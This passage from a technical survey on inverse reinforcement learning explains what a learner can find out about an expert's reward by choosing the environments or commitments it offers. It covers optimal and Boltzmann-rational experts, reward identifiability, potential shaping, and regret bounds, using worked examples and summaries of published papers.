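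They tested this on their 10-by-10 grid, where the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5. The learner watched the expert in a new maze each round. After 25 mazes, the greedy learner's largest error was 0.27 on average over 20 simulations. Two other learners picked their mazes at random. The better of them had an error of 0.97 after 25 mazes, a level the greedy learner reached after 16. The random learners also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no further information about the reward.

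Computing the greedy choice exactly isn't feasible, so the learner in the experiment compared only ten randomly drawn mazes per round, using 1,000 sampled rewards to estimate the volumes. It drew the ten from the same distribution as one of the random learners, which suggests that its advantage came from choosing well among ordinary mazes. But most of the improvement over a single maze came from using several, since even the better random learner cut the error to less than a fifth of what it was with one maze.

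### A single commitment that identifies the reward

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove a result that looks even stronger. If the expert is optimal and the learner's policies can induce any dynamics for it, then some single commitment has an optimal response that leaves only constant rewards and positive affine transformations of the true reward feasible. These transformations multiply the true reward by a positive number and add a constant.

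The authors call the assumption about the dynamics very strong. The learner's policy can only average over the learner's actions, so to induce every possible dynamics, the learner needs a separate action for every way of assigning a definite next state to each of the expert's actions. With three states and two expert actions, the learner needs nine actions in every state. In the 392-state maze, where the learner has six actions, it would need about 24 billion.

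The proof works by choosing the dynamics so that the expert's choices produce exactly the inequalities that enclose the true reward. In an example with three states, the rewards are $(r_1, r_2, r_3) = (0, 1, 2)$ and the expert has two actions. Action $b_1$ leads to each state with probability 1/3, wherever the expert is. If the expert uses $b_1$ everywhere, its expected future reward after the current state is the same from every state, so the value of a state is its own reward plus a constant. The expert can therefore choose between the two actions by comparing the average reward of the next state under each.

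Action $b_2$ has different probabilities in each state:

| Current state | Chances that b₂ leads to states 1, 2 and 3 | What choosing b₁ implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | $r_1 - 2r_2 + r_3 \ge 0$ |
| 2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | $r_1 - 2r_2 + r_3 \le 0$ |
| 3 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | $r_3 \ge r_1$ |

In state 1, for example, choosing $b_1$ means that $\tfrac13(r_1 + r_2 + r_3)$ is at least $\tfrac16 r_1 + \tfrac23 r_2 + \tfrac16 r_3$. Multiplying by 6 and rearranging gives the inequality in the table.

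If the expert chooses $b_1$ in all three states, the inequalities from states 1 and 2 together imply $r_1 - 2r_2 + r_3 = 0$, so $r_2$ is halfway between $r_1$ and $r_3$. The inequality from state 3 implies $r_3 \ge r_1$. Every feasible reward therefore has the form $(c,\, c+k,\, c+2k)$ with $k \ge 0$, which is the true reward up to scale and shift.

### Checking a guess

The learner could only design $b_2$ by knowing that the middle reward was halfway between the other two. A learner that knew this would have nothing left to find out, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to search for an unknown reward. Kleine Büning and colleagues use it to check a guess. The learner commits to the policy that would identify the reward if the guess were correct, then observes the expert's response. It accepts the guess if only the guess and its positive affine transformations remain feasible, and rejects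 it otherwise. According to their corollary, one episode is always enough for this check.

The check has a weakness, however. With the true rewards $(0, 1, 2)$, the expert is indifferent between its two actions in states 1 and 2, because both lead to an average reward of 1. Only in state 3 does it have a reason to prefer $b_1$, since $b_2$ would give it just 1/3. The proof takes the response to be $b_1$ in every state, but an optimal expert could equally well choose $b_2$ in state 1, in state 2 or in both. The following calculation is not part of the published proof. It applies Ng and Russell's test to each of the four optimal responses:

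| State 1 | State 2 | Rewards that remain feasible |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ | b₁ | $r_2$ halfway between $r_1$ and $r_3$, and $r_3 \ge r_1$ |
| b₂ | b₂ | the same |
| b₁ | b₂ | $r_2$ halfway or lower, and $r_3 \ge r_1$ |
| b₂ | b₁ | $r_2$ halfway or higher, and $(3+\gamma)\,r_3 \ge 3r_1 + \gamma r_2$ |

Take the last row, and write $V_1, V_2, V_3$ for the values of the states under the expert's policy. Choosing $b_2$ in state 1 is optimal only if $V_1 - 2V_2 + V_3 \le 0$, and choosing $b_1$ in state 2 requires exactly the same. Solving for the values gives

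$$V_1 - 2V_2 + V_3 = \frac{r_1 - 2r_2 + r_3}{1 + \gamma/6},$$

so both choices show that $r_2$ is at least halfway, and nothing limits it to halfway. The rewards $(0, 2, 1)$ remain feasible, for instance, and under them state 2 is the best state, not state 3.

The learner would then reject a correct guess. It can't avoid this by interpreting the response more carefully, because an expert with the rewards $(0, 1.5, 2)$ would respond in the same way, and would have a strict preference in every state. If the guess passes, it is correct, provided that the true reward isn't constant. The one-episode check therefore confirms a correct guess only if the expert breaks its ties in a helpful way. An expert that tossed a coin in each state would do so half the time. Repeating the commitment would help with such an expert, since the learner can combine the constraints from different responses, but not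 with one that always breaks ties in the same way.

Ties are a familiar problem in Stackelberg games, where authors usually assume that the follower breaks them in the leader's favour. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) notes that a leader can often achieve this by changing its strategy very slightly. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) cites a result that in most games the leader can get almost the same payoff without the assumption.

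A slight change also helps here, but it identifies the reward only approximately. Suppose the learner moves one percentage point of $b_2$'s probability from state 3 to state 1, both when the expert is in state 1 and when it is in state 2. An expert with the rewards $(0, 1, 2)$ now strictly prefers $b_1$ everywhere. From its response, the learner can infer that the middle reward lies between 47% and 53% of the way from the lowest to the highest. A smaller change would narrow this range. The learner can use this method to check a guess about the reward to within a tolerance, and a correct guess always passes.

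With three or more states, no finite number of responses can identify a reward exactly unless the expert is indifferent somewhere. If the expert strictly preferred every choice it made, all the inequalities would hold with slack, so a slightly different reward would satisfy them too. Theorem 2 of Kleine Büning and colleagues is therefore best understood as showing what one well-chosen environment can reveal in principle. In practice, a learner facing an optimal expert can expect to identify the reward only to some chosen precision, as in the bisection.

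### What a learner with less control cannot find out

A learner with limited influence can still identify the reward if it can give the expert the right choices. The faulty switch allows only values of $p$ between 0.3 and 0.8, but the bisection works as well as before because the expert changes doors at 0.7, which is within that range.

If $p$ can only range from 0.3 to 0.6, the expert always goes left. Its responses at the two ends of the range leave 45% of the possible rewards feasible, compared with 50% after a single episode at $p = 0.5$. Trying values in between rules out no more rewards, since any reward that makes the left door better at both ends also makes it better everywhere in between. The learner will never find out whether A is worth more than C, but that does no harm here because the expert goes to room B whatever the learner does.

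Suppose instead that room A is worth 1, room B is worth 0 and room C is worth 0.5, and that the switch works perfectly. The expert then goes right at every $p$ from 0 to 1, because both rooms behind the right door are better than B. The learner finds out that B is the worst room but gets no evidence about whether A or C is better. If it settles on C, it loses 0.5 in every episode. To compare A and C, it would need to make one door lead to A and the other to C, which the switch doesn't allow. So even the highest possible influence doesn't guarantee that the learner can find out which room is best.

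Some parts of a reward stay hidden because they depend on things the expert can't affect. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for identifying a reward up to an additive constant from behaviour under several different dynamics. It also gives a negative result for exogenous variables, the parts of the state that develop independently of the expert's actions. For example, an expert that can't change the weather can't show through its actions that it likes rain.

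Kleine Büning and colleagues leave open how regret depends on the learner's power over the transitions. They expect any bounds would have to include some measure of this power. Their algorithm for an optimal expert, which uses linear programming, relies on a weaker assumption than control over all the dynamics.

### When the tasks come from outside

Sometimes the learner doesn't choose the environments. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that acts on behalf of a person in one task after another. The person's own reward stays the same across tasks, and each task adds its own known reward. In their example of a self-driving car, the task might reward parking in a tight space, while the person also cares about not boxing in the neighbouring cars. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If this policy is worse than the best one by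 more than $\varepsilon$, the person counts it as a mistake and demonstrates what they would have done.

The authors first let the agent choose the tasks, which allows it to identify the reward quickly. Every task can use the same environment, where the expert either stays in its current state or moves to a reference state worth 0. The agent changes only the task reward, and for each state it searches for the value at which the expert switches between staying and leaving. It can search all the states at once without first finding the best and worst ones, so the number of tasks is $O(\log(1/\varepsilon))$ however many states there are. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, eight tasks locate them all to within 0.01. As with Zhang and Parkes's payments, this reveals the scale of the reward and leaves only an additive constant unknown.

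Payments have limits if the agent can't also choose the environment. Amin and colleagues describe each policy by how often it visits each state. If changing the reward in some direction changes the value of every policy by the same amount, the agent can't learn from any payment how much the expert cares about that direction. This is why the agent couldn't use payments to learn whether the expert preferred room A or room C when $p$ was fixed at 0.5.

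If the tasks come from outside, identification is generally impossible, since the same task might come up every time. But an agent that keeps getting the same task needs only one demonstration to do it well. The authors therefore ask how many mistakes the agent can make in total, even if an adversary picks the tasks. Their algorithm goes as follows:

1. The agent keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains all the rewards it still considers possible.
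2. It plans each task as though the reward at the centre of the ellipsoid were correct.
3. After a mistake, the demonstration rules out at least half of the ellipsoid. The agent draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the rest and continues from there.

Each mistake shrinks the volume of remaining candidate rewards by at least a fixed percentage, about 4.4% for rewards with ten unknown components. Rewards very close to the true one always remain, so the volume cannot shrink indefinitely, and with $d$ components the agent makes at most $O(d^2 \log(d/\varepsilon))$ mistakes. For ten components and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the explicit bound in the proof is about 1,065 mistakes, however many tasks follow. An adversary can also force any algorithm to make on the order of $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes. The number of components therefore matters when the agent does not choose its tasks, whereas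 an agent that does can learn about all the components at once.

The guarantee requires the person to notice every serious mistake and then demonstrate a complete policy. If the person shows only a single trajectory from the state where the agent went wrong, the agent has to pool many demonstrations before each cut, and the bound grows by a factor of roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$.

Researchers have since found much tighter bounds on the total loss in a closely related problem, online inverse linear optimization. In each round, a learner recommends one of several options, which in reinforcement learning would be policies, and then sees which one an expert would have chosen. The loss in each round is how much worse the recommendation was than the expert's choice, by the expert's own standard. In *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) compare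 the learner to a junior doctor who watches a senior colleague choose treatments without hearing the reasons.

Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, gave an efficient method whose total loss grows in proportion to $d$ and to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, proved that the total can stay below a constant multiple of $\sqrt{d}$ however many rounds there are, which is the best possible dependence on $d$. But the constant was about two million, and although each round was proven to finish, there was no proven limit on how long it could take. A month later, Gupta and colleagues lowered the bound to $13\sqrt{d}$ with a deterministic polynomial-time method. With 100 attributes ($d = 100$), the learner loses less than 130 in total, and at most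 2 on any single recommendation. The known lower bound on the total is 10.

A limit on the total loss also limits the number of large mistakes, but Sakaue notes that the $\sqrt{d}$ guarantee still allows infinitely many imperfect recommendations, as long as their losses keep getting smaller. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) does obtain a finite number of mistakes for problems whose options consist of whole numbers. Amin and colleagues had shown that if no task could make an agent err by more than $\varepsilon$, the agent has identified the reward to within $\varepsilon$. An agent that can't choose its tasks can't ensure that it reaches this point.

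## What do an imperfect expert's mistakes reveal?

An optimal expert's choice shows which option is better, but not by how much. In the two-door example, it goes left at $p = 0.5$ whether room B is slightly or far better than the gamble behind the right door. A Boltzmann-rational expert sometimes takes the worse door, and does so more often when the two doors are close in value. A learner that knows how often this happens can work out the difference in value.

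### From frequencies to reward differences

For two actions $a$ and $b$ in the same state, the Boltzmann formula gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \beta\,\big(Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)\big).$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the two actions. It is zero if the expert chooses both equally often and grows in proportion to the difference between their values.

Suppose the expert has $\beta = 5$ and the learner knows this. At $p = 0.5$ the expert goes right about 27% of the time, so the log-odds of going right are $\log(0.27/0.73) \approx -1$. Dividing by 5 shows that the right door is worth 0.2 less than the left one. At $p = 1$ the expert goes right about 82% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.5 and a difference of 0.3 in favour of the right door. The learner now has two equations:

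$$\tfrac12 R(A) + \tfrac12 R(C) - R(B) = -0.2, \qquad R(A) - R(B) = 0.3.$$

In their solution, A's reward is 0.3 above B's and C's is 0.7 below B's, which matches the true rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Two commitments are therefore enough to recover every difference in reward between the rooms, including the scale, which cannot be recovered from an optimal expert's responses.

If the learner doesn't know $\beta$, it can recover only $\beta$ times each difference. An expert with $\beta = 10$ and differences half as large would behave the same way. The learner can still recover the ratios of the differences, so it can tell that B lies 70% of the way from C to A.

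Mistakes can also settle questions that an optimal expert leaves open. If the switch only allows values of $p$ between 0.3 and 0.6, an optimal expert never shows whether A is better than C. An expert with $\beta = 5$ goes right 12% of the time at $p = 0.3$ and 38% at $p = 0.6$. The expert goes right more often when room A is more likely, so A must be better than C. Mistakes also reveal this when A is worth 1, B is worth 0 and C is worth 0.5. An optimal expert then goes right at every $p$, but one with $\beta = 5$ does so 92% of the time at $p = 0$ and 99% at $p = 1$.

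All this assumes that the learner knows the frequencies exactly. If it has to estimate them by counting trips, the number of trips it needs depends heavily on $\beta$. The Fisher information measures how much one trip reveals about the difference in value between the two doors. It equals $\beta^2 w(1-w)$, where $w$ is the share of trips to the right. The table gives estimates, based on this formula, of how many trips at $p = 0.5$ are needed to measure the difference of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.02.

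| β | Share of trips to the right | Trips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | about 10,000 |
| 5 | 27% | about 510 |
| 12 | 8% | about 230 |
| 50 | 0.005% | about 22,000 |

An expert with $\beta = 1$ chooses almost at random, so its choices reveal little about its preferences. One with $\beta = 50$ would make about one mistake in 22,000 trips. The most informative expert for this comparison has $\beta$ near 12. A learner facing a more reliable expert would do better to move $p$ closer to 0.7, where even that expert chooses inconsistently.

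### Learning a follower's payoffs

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) used this observation to derive guarantees for one-shot games in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*. The leader has $m$ actions, the follower has $n$, and the leader doesn't know the follower's payoff for any of the $mn$ combinations. Their interests may differ. In each round the leader commits to a mixture of its actions, and the follower responds by the Boltzmann formula (called quantal response in game theory) with a known $\beta$.

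If the leader sees the follower's response probabilities, $m$ commitments are enough, however many actions the follower has. From the probabilities under each commitment, the leader can work out all the differences between the follower's expected payoffs for that mixture. If the $m$ mixtures are linearly independent, the leader can then solve for the differences under each of its actions. For each leader action, a constant added to all of the follower's payoffs remains unknown, but it never affects what the follower does. The two-door learner has two switch positions, so it needs two commitments, as in the calculation above.

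More realistically, the leader sees one sampled action per round. Wu and colleagues prove that their method then needs a number of rounds proportional to

$$\frac{m \log(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\varepsilon^2}$$

to recover the payoffs to within $\varepsilon/\beta$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The error here is the average over all payoffs, after removing the harmless constants. The number $\rho$ is the smallest probability with which the follower plays any of its actions during learning, typically around $1/n$. It matters because log-odds depend on relative frequencies, and the leader has to wait a long time to count a rare action accurately.

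Against a perfectly rational follower, earlier methods needed a number of rounds that grew as a high-degree polynomial in the size of the game, and exponentially in the worst case. Amin and Singh's searches were fast because their learner could build any gamble and saw a choice in every state, whereas this leader can only mix its own actions and sees one choice at a time.

A perfectly rational follower may also hide payoffs that matter. In one of the paper's examples, the follower gets 0.9 from its first action and 1 from its second, whatever the leader does. A perfectly rational follower never plays the first action, so the leader can't find out how close the follower came to playing it. Experiments with people have produced an estimate of $\beta = 7.6$, and a follower like that would play the first action about 32% of the time. When it does, the leader gets either 100 or −99, depending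 on the leader's own choice. A leader that expected perfect rationality would choose the option that gives it 1.1 against the second action but −99 against the first, and would lose about 31 per round on average.

In the proposed method, the leader plays each of its $m$ actions without mixing, counts the follower's responses and finds the payoffs that best fit the counts. In simulated games with ten actions on each side, this method clearly outperformed learners that spread their rounds over 100, 1,000 or 10,000 different commitments, because those learners had too few observations of each. For more rational followers, Wu and colleagues added a rule that replaces any commitment that nearly always draws the same response. This helped, but accuracy still fell as $\beta$ rose further. They also report that their experiments, all on simulated games, suggest the method works when followers don't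 obey the quantal response formula exactly.

The leader could also choose each action for the information it is likely to produce, as in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*. After every round, the leader estimates the unknown parameters of the follower's cost function by maximum likelihood, then picks the action that would have the highest Fisher information if this estimate were correct. With several parameters the Fisher information is a matrix, so the leader maximises a single number computed from it. The paper tries the sum of the diagonal entries, the determinant and the smallest eigenvalue. Maximising the smallest eigenvalue guards against measuring some combination of parameters poorly.

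In a second version, the leader minimises its own expected cost minus a bonus for information, and the weight of the bonus shrinks to zero over time.

The simulations used quadratic costs with three unknown parameters. In 50 runs of 20 rounds each, all three criteria gave lower-variance estimates than random actions did. In 300 runs of 100 rounds each, the leader with the information bonus got close to its best action sooner than a leader that only minimised expected cost. Later the two performed about equally well.

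The leader without a bonus probably caught up because the paper assumes that any two different parameter values lead to different response probabilities for every leader action. Under this assumption, even a leader that never explores keeps learning about all the parameters. The two-door example violates the assumption, so a learner that stays at $p = 0.5$ never finds out whether A or C is better, however many mistakes it sees.

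### Potential shaping

In a longer task, an action's Q-value includes the rewards of everything that follows. A difference in Q-values may therefore come from the actions' immediate rewards or from later ones, and the learner has to separate the two.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study this problem for an expert that maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, equal to $1/\beta$ times the entropy of its action choices. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann-rational expert's, but its Q-values account for the expert continuing to randomise later. The reward $r(s,a)$ may depend on both the state and the action.

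Suppose the learner knows the dynamics, $\beta$ and the expert's exact policy in one environment. It can then pick any number $v(s)$ for each state, and the reward

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta} \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

will explain the policy perfectly, with $v$ as the expert's value function. The authors confirm this by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards, but the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. The other $n$ are the values of $v$, which the policy leaves completely open.

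Changing $v$ amounts to potential shaping, which assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The expert's total reward changes by the same amount whatever it does, so it has no reason to behave differently. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

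The two-door example shows the ambiguity if we allow the expert to care about which door it uses, apart from the room behind it. Here are three sets of rewards for an expert with $\beta = 5$:

| Left door | Right door | Room A | Room B | Room C | Goes right at p = 0.5 | Goes right at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 27% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27% | 82% |

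The first row contains the true rewards. In the second row, the expert cares only about the doors, and each door has a reward equal to the average value of what lies behind it at $p = 0.5$. No amount of watching the expert at $p = 0.5$ could distinguish these two rows, but they lead to different behaviour at $p = 1$, because an expert that cares only about doors doesn't react to the switch.

The third row fits at every $p$. The left door always leads to room B, so the learner can't tell whether the expert likes the door or the room. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general pattern, in which two environments fail to identify a reward if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward. Here, moving 0.7 from room B to the left door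 is a valid shaping in both environments.

### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments remove the ambiguity, except for a constant added to every reward. Each environment has its own version of the formula above, with its own policy, dynamics and unknown values ($v_1$ or $v_2$). Both versions must produce the same reward, so setting them equal gives one linear equation for each state and action, with $2|\mathcal{S}|$ unknowns in total, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states.

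In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland and colleagues turned this into a test that a computer can carry out. The two environments identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma P^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma P^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma P^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1.$$

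Here $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ are the tables of next-state probabilities for action $a$ in the two environments. The rank is the number of independent columns in the matrix, which has one column for each unknown. It can't reach $2|\mathcal{S}|$, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the policy. If the environments are identical, the right half of the matrix repeats the left half and the rank is at most $|\mathcal{S}|$. A learner with no influence on the dynamics therefore can't remove the shaping ambiguity by trying different policies.

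The condition often holds. Rolland and colleagues generated random dynamics for 18 states and five actions 100 times, and the rank was the required 35 every time. The condition also held for two versions of a 100-square grid, where random moves replaced the expert's 20% of the time in one version and 40% in the other. In both experiments they recovered the reward up to a constant.

A pair of environments may pass the test and still be of little practical use, because the theorem assumes the policies are known exactly. In the two-door example with no rewards for doors, the commitments $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.51$ identify the reward in principle. But their log-odds differ by only 0.05, and with 1,000 trips at each, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.10, so the learner couldn't even be confident that A was better than C. Between $p = 0.5$ and $p = 1$, the log-odds differ by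 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.11.

The same applies to errors in the dynamics. A tiny error can change the rank of a matrix, so Rolland and colleagues give a stricter test for estimated dynamics that requires a margin that grows with the error. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a reliable initial estimate, then selects those that would reduce its uncertainty most.

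*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses how fast the error falls with more data, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features and an estimator based on the same entropy bonus. With $n$ expert trajectories, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, so halving the error takes about four times as many trajectories. In their measure of error, features that hardly affect the expert's behaviour count for little, and differences that no demonstration in that environment could reveal don't count at all. More data from the same environment therefore doesn't remove the shaping ambiguity.

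### When the learner can live with the ambiguity

A learner may not need to identify the reward if every reward that fits the expert's behavior leads to the right policy in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues also show that this holds exactly when watching the expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further.

A test of the idea used a grid with wind that the expert couldn't influence, so no number of environments could fully identify the reward. After four environments with different wind patterns, further ones added nothing. A policy planned with the estimated reward was then optimal under a wind pattern absent from the data, even though the estimate was wrong.

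The third row of the two-door table is harmless for the same reason. It correctly predicts the expert's choice at every $p$ and would mislead the learner only if someone changed where the left door leads.

Knowing more about the form of the reward also helps. Rolland and colleagues modelled a firm whose profits depend on outside shocks to its productivity. In general, two environments weren't enough to identify the firm's reward, because the matrix had rank 552 when it needed 799. But once they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, they could recover it exactly, with no unknown constant.

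### Why it matters that the reward depends only on the state

Kleine Büning and colleagues assume that rewards depend only on the state, which removes much of the shaping ambiguity. Shaping usually changes the rewards of two actions in the same state by different amounts, because the actions lead to different next states. The shaped reward then depends on the action too, so the learner can rule it out. The ambiguity remains for potentials whose average over the next state is the same for every action.

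Cao and colleagues prove that a single environment identifies a state-only reward, up to a constant, exactly when the only such potentials are constant ones. The two-door example at $p = 0.5$ doesn't meet this condition, because raising room A and lowering room C by the same amount leaves the value of both doors unchanged. If the hall had a third door that always led to room A, the learner could infer all the differences from the expert's frequencies at the three doors, without touching the switch. Changing the environment is therefore most useful when the expert has few actions or when several of them lead to similar places.

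These theorems assume an expert that allows for its own future randomness. The Boltzmann-rational expert of Kleine Büning and colleagues doesn't, since it ranks its actions by $Q^*$, as though it would act optimally from the next step on. A short calculation, which is not in either paper, shows that the same conditions apply to it. The expert's most frequent action has a Q-value of $V^*(s)$, and the log-odds show how far every other action falls below that. The reward is therefore

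$$r(s,a) = V^*(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') + \tfrac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\max_b \pi(b \mid s)}.$$

The learner can compute the last term from the expert's policy. The first two terms contain the unknown values in the same way as before, so comparing two environments gives the same matrix and rank condition. If $\beta$ is unknown, so is the scale of the reward.

### Inferring the reward and β together

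The learner often sees far too few trajectories to estimate action frequencies in every state. It also can't rule out rewards as it would with an optimal expert. At $p = 1$, an expert with $\beta = 5$ goes left 18% of the time, and a learner that treated that choice as optimal would permanently discard the true reward.

Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore adapt Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which makes rewards more or less probable without excluding them. The learner starts with prior probabilities for the reward and for $\beta$. After $t$ episodes, the posterior probability of each pair $(r, \beta)$ is

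$$\mathbb{P}(r, \beta \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; \mathbb{P}(r)\,\mathbb{P}(\beta) \prod_{i=1}^{t} \prod_{h} \pi^2(b_{i,h} \mid s_{i,h}, \pi^1_i, r, \beta),$$

where $s_{i,h}$ and $b_{i,h}$ are the state and the expert's action at step $h$ of episode $i$. Each factor is the probability that a Boltzmann-rational expert with this reward and this $\beta$ would have chosen the observed action. To compute it, the learner needs the Q-values in the environment that its own commitment $\pi^1_i$ induced in that episode. The formula thus combines evidence from all the environments while reading each response in its context.

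Suppose the learner knows that $\beta = 5$ and is deciding between the true rewards and a false set in which A is worth 0, B is worth 0.7 and C is worth 1. At $p = 0.5$ the expert would go right 27% of the time under either set, so its choice doesn't change the odds. At $p = 1$ it would go right 82% of the time under the true rewards and 3% under the false ones. If the learner starts with equal odds, one trip to the right makes the true rewards about 28 times as likely as the false ones. A trip to the left would make the false ones about five times as likely as the true ones, but a few more trips would probably correct this.

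The authors restrict rewards to non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and use a prior that makes all such rewards equally likely. They give $\beta$ an exponential prior, which favours smaller values. Even with this restriction, the data can't fully separate the reward from $\beta$. In the two-door example, rewards of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 with $\beta = 10$ predict the same behaviour as rewards of about 0.59, 0.41 and 0 with $\beta = 8.5$, so the choice between them depends on the prior. This doesn't hurt the learner, because all its possible commitments rank in the same order under both.

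With hundreds of states, the learner can't calculate the posterior for every possible reward, so it draws samples using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. It starts from some reward and some value of $\beta$.
2. It proposes a small change to the reward and a new value of $\beta$.
3. It compares the posterior probability of the new pair with that of the old one, correcting for any tendency to propose one more readily than the other. If the ratio is at least 1, it moves to the new pair. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio.
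4. It repeats the last two steps many times and records where it is after each one.

In the long run, the learner visits each pair in proportion to its posterior probability. It needs only ratios of these probabilities, so it doesn't have to compute the total over all rewards that would normalize them. But every proposed reward requires new Q-values for each past commitment, so sampling slows as episodes accumulate. After each episode the learner averages its samples, plans its next commitment for an expert with the average reward and $\beta$, and later resumes sampling from where it stopped.

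The authors tested this with an expert whose $\beta$ was 10, which the learner didn't know. Each episode had a 10% chance of ending at each step, so a typical trajectory showed only about ten of the expert's choices. More trajectories from a single environment improved the learner's estimate, whereas an optimal expert would have revealed nothing new by repeating a choice. Trajectories from new environments improved the estimate much more.

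## Can the learner cooperate well while it is still learning?

Each commitment determines both how much reward the two agents collect in this episode and what the learner finds out for later ones. These two aims can conflict. In the two-door example, a learner that commits to $p = 0.5$ finds out that room B is worth at least the average of A and C, but incurs a regret of 0.3. Committing to $p = 1$ incurs no regret, but an optimal expert's response reveals only that room A is worth at least as much as B.

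To estimate the value of B precisely, the learner has to keep $p$ near 0.7 and loses about 0.3 in every episode. It loses 2.93 in total over ten episodes of the bisection, but only 0.55 of this comes from the first two, which are enough to determine the best commitment.

The learner may need even less than that. Suppose it starts at $p = 1$ and sees the expert go right. Room C could still be the best room, since the expert couldn't reach it. But if the learner initially had no reason to prefer C to A, further tests with this switch won't provide one. If the expert goes left at some lower $p$, C is worth no more than A. If the expert always goes right, C may be as good as A, but nothing suggests it is better. So the learner can stay at $p = 1$ and have no regret, even without knowing what B is worth or being sure that $p = 1$ is best.

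### Acting on a feasible guess

Kleine Büning and colleagues propose an algorithm that doesn't try to identify the reward at all. It is for an optimal expert whose whole policy the learner sees after each episode. The learner starts with any commitment and then repeats four steps:

1. It commits to its current policy and observes the expert's response.
2. It adds the inequalities from this response to those from earlier episodes.
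3. It draws a random vector $c$, with one number for each state, and finds the feasible reward $r$ that maximises $\sum_s c(s)\,r(s)$.
4. It works out a commitment that would be optimal if $r$ were the true reward, and uses it in the next episode.

The third step is a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. The learner considers only rewards that are non-negative and add up to 1. This loses no generality when the expert is optimal, because any reward can be shifted and rescaled into this form. If the program returns the constant reward, the learner draws a new $c$.

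A linear program normally returns a corner of the feasible set. Suppose the two-door learner starts at $p = 0.5$ and sees the expert go left. If the rewards of the three rooms add up to 1, the feasible set is a triangle with these corners:

| Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Best commitment under this guess | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | p = 1 | The expert goes right, and there is no regret |
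| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | p = 0 | The expert unexpectedly goes left, which rules out the guess |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | any p | It depends on which p the learner picks |

If every direction of $c$ is equally likely, the learner picks each corner a third of the time. The first guess gets the size of the rewards wrong but still leads to perfect cooperation. The second guess leads to a bad commitment, which the learner discovers immediately.

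In the fourth step, the best commitment depends on how the expert will respond to it. Lemma 2 of the paper shows that, with an optimal expert, the learner can plan as though it controlled both agents, find the best joint policy, and commit to its own half. The expert will choose the best response available, which is at least as good as the other half of that policy. No pair of policies can beat the best joint policy, so the learner's half is an optimal commitment. Planning for two agents is therefore an ordinary single-agent problem, with 24 pairs of actions per state in the paper's maze, and a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

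This shortcut depends on the shared reward. When the leader and follower have different rewards, as in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025), working out the best action state by state no longer gives the right answer, and finding the leader's best deterministic policy without memory is NP-hard.

### Why wrong guesses usually get ruled out

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that the algorithm's average regret tends to zero with probability 1, assuming that the expert is optimal and chooses at random among equally good responses. The result also requires bad guesses about the reward to be detectable: whenever a guess leads to a joint policy that is suboptimal under the true reward, the expert must have some response that is optimal under the true reward but suboptimal under the guess.

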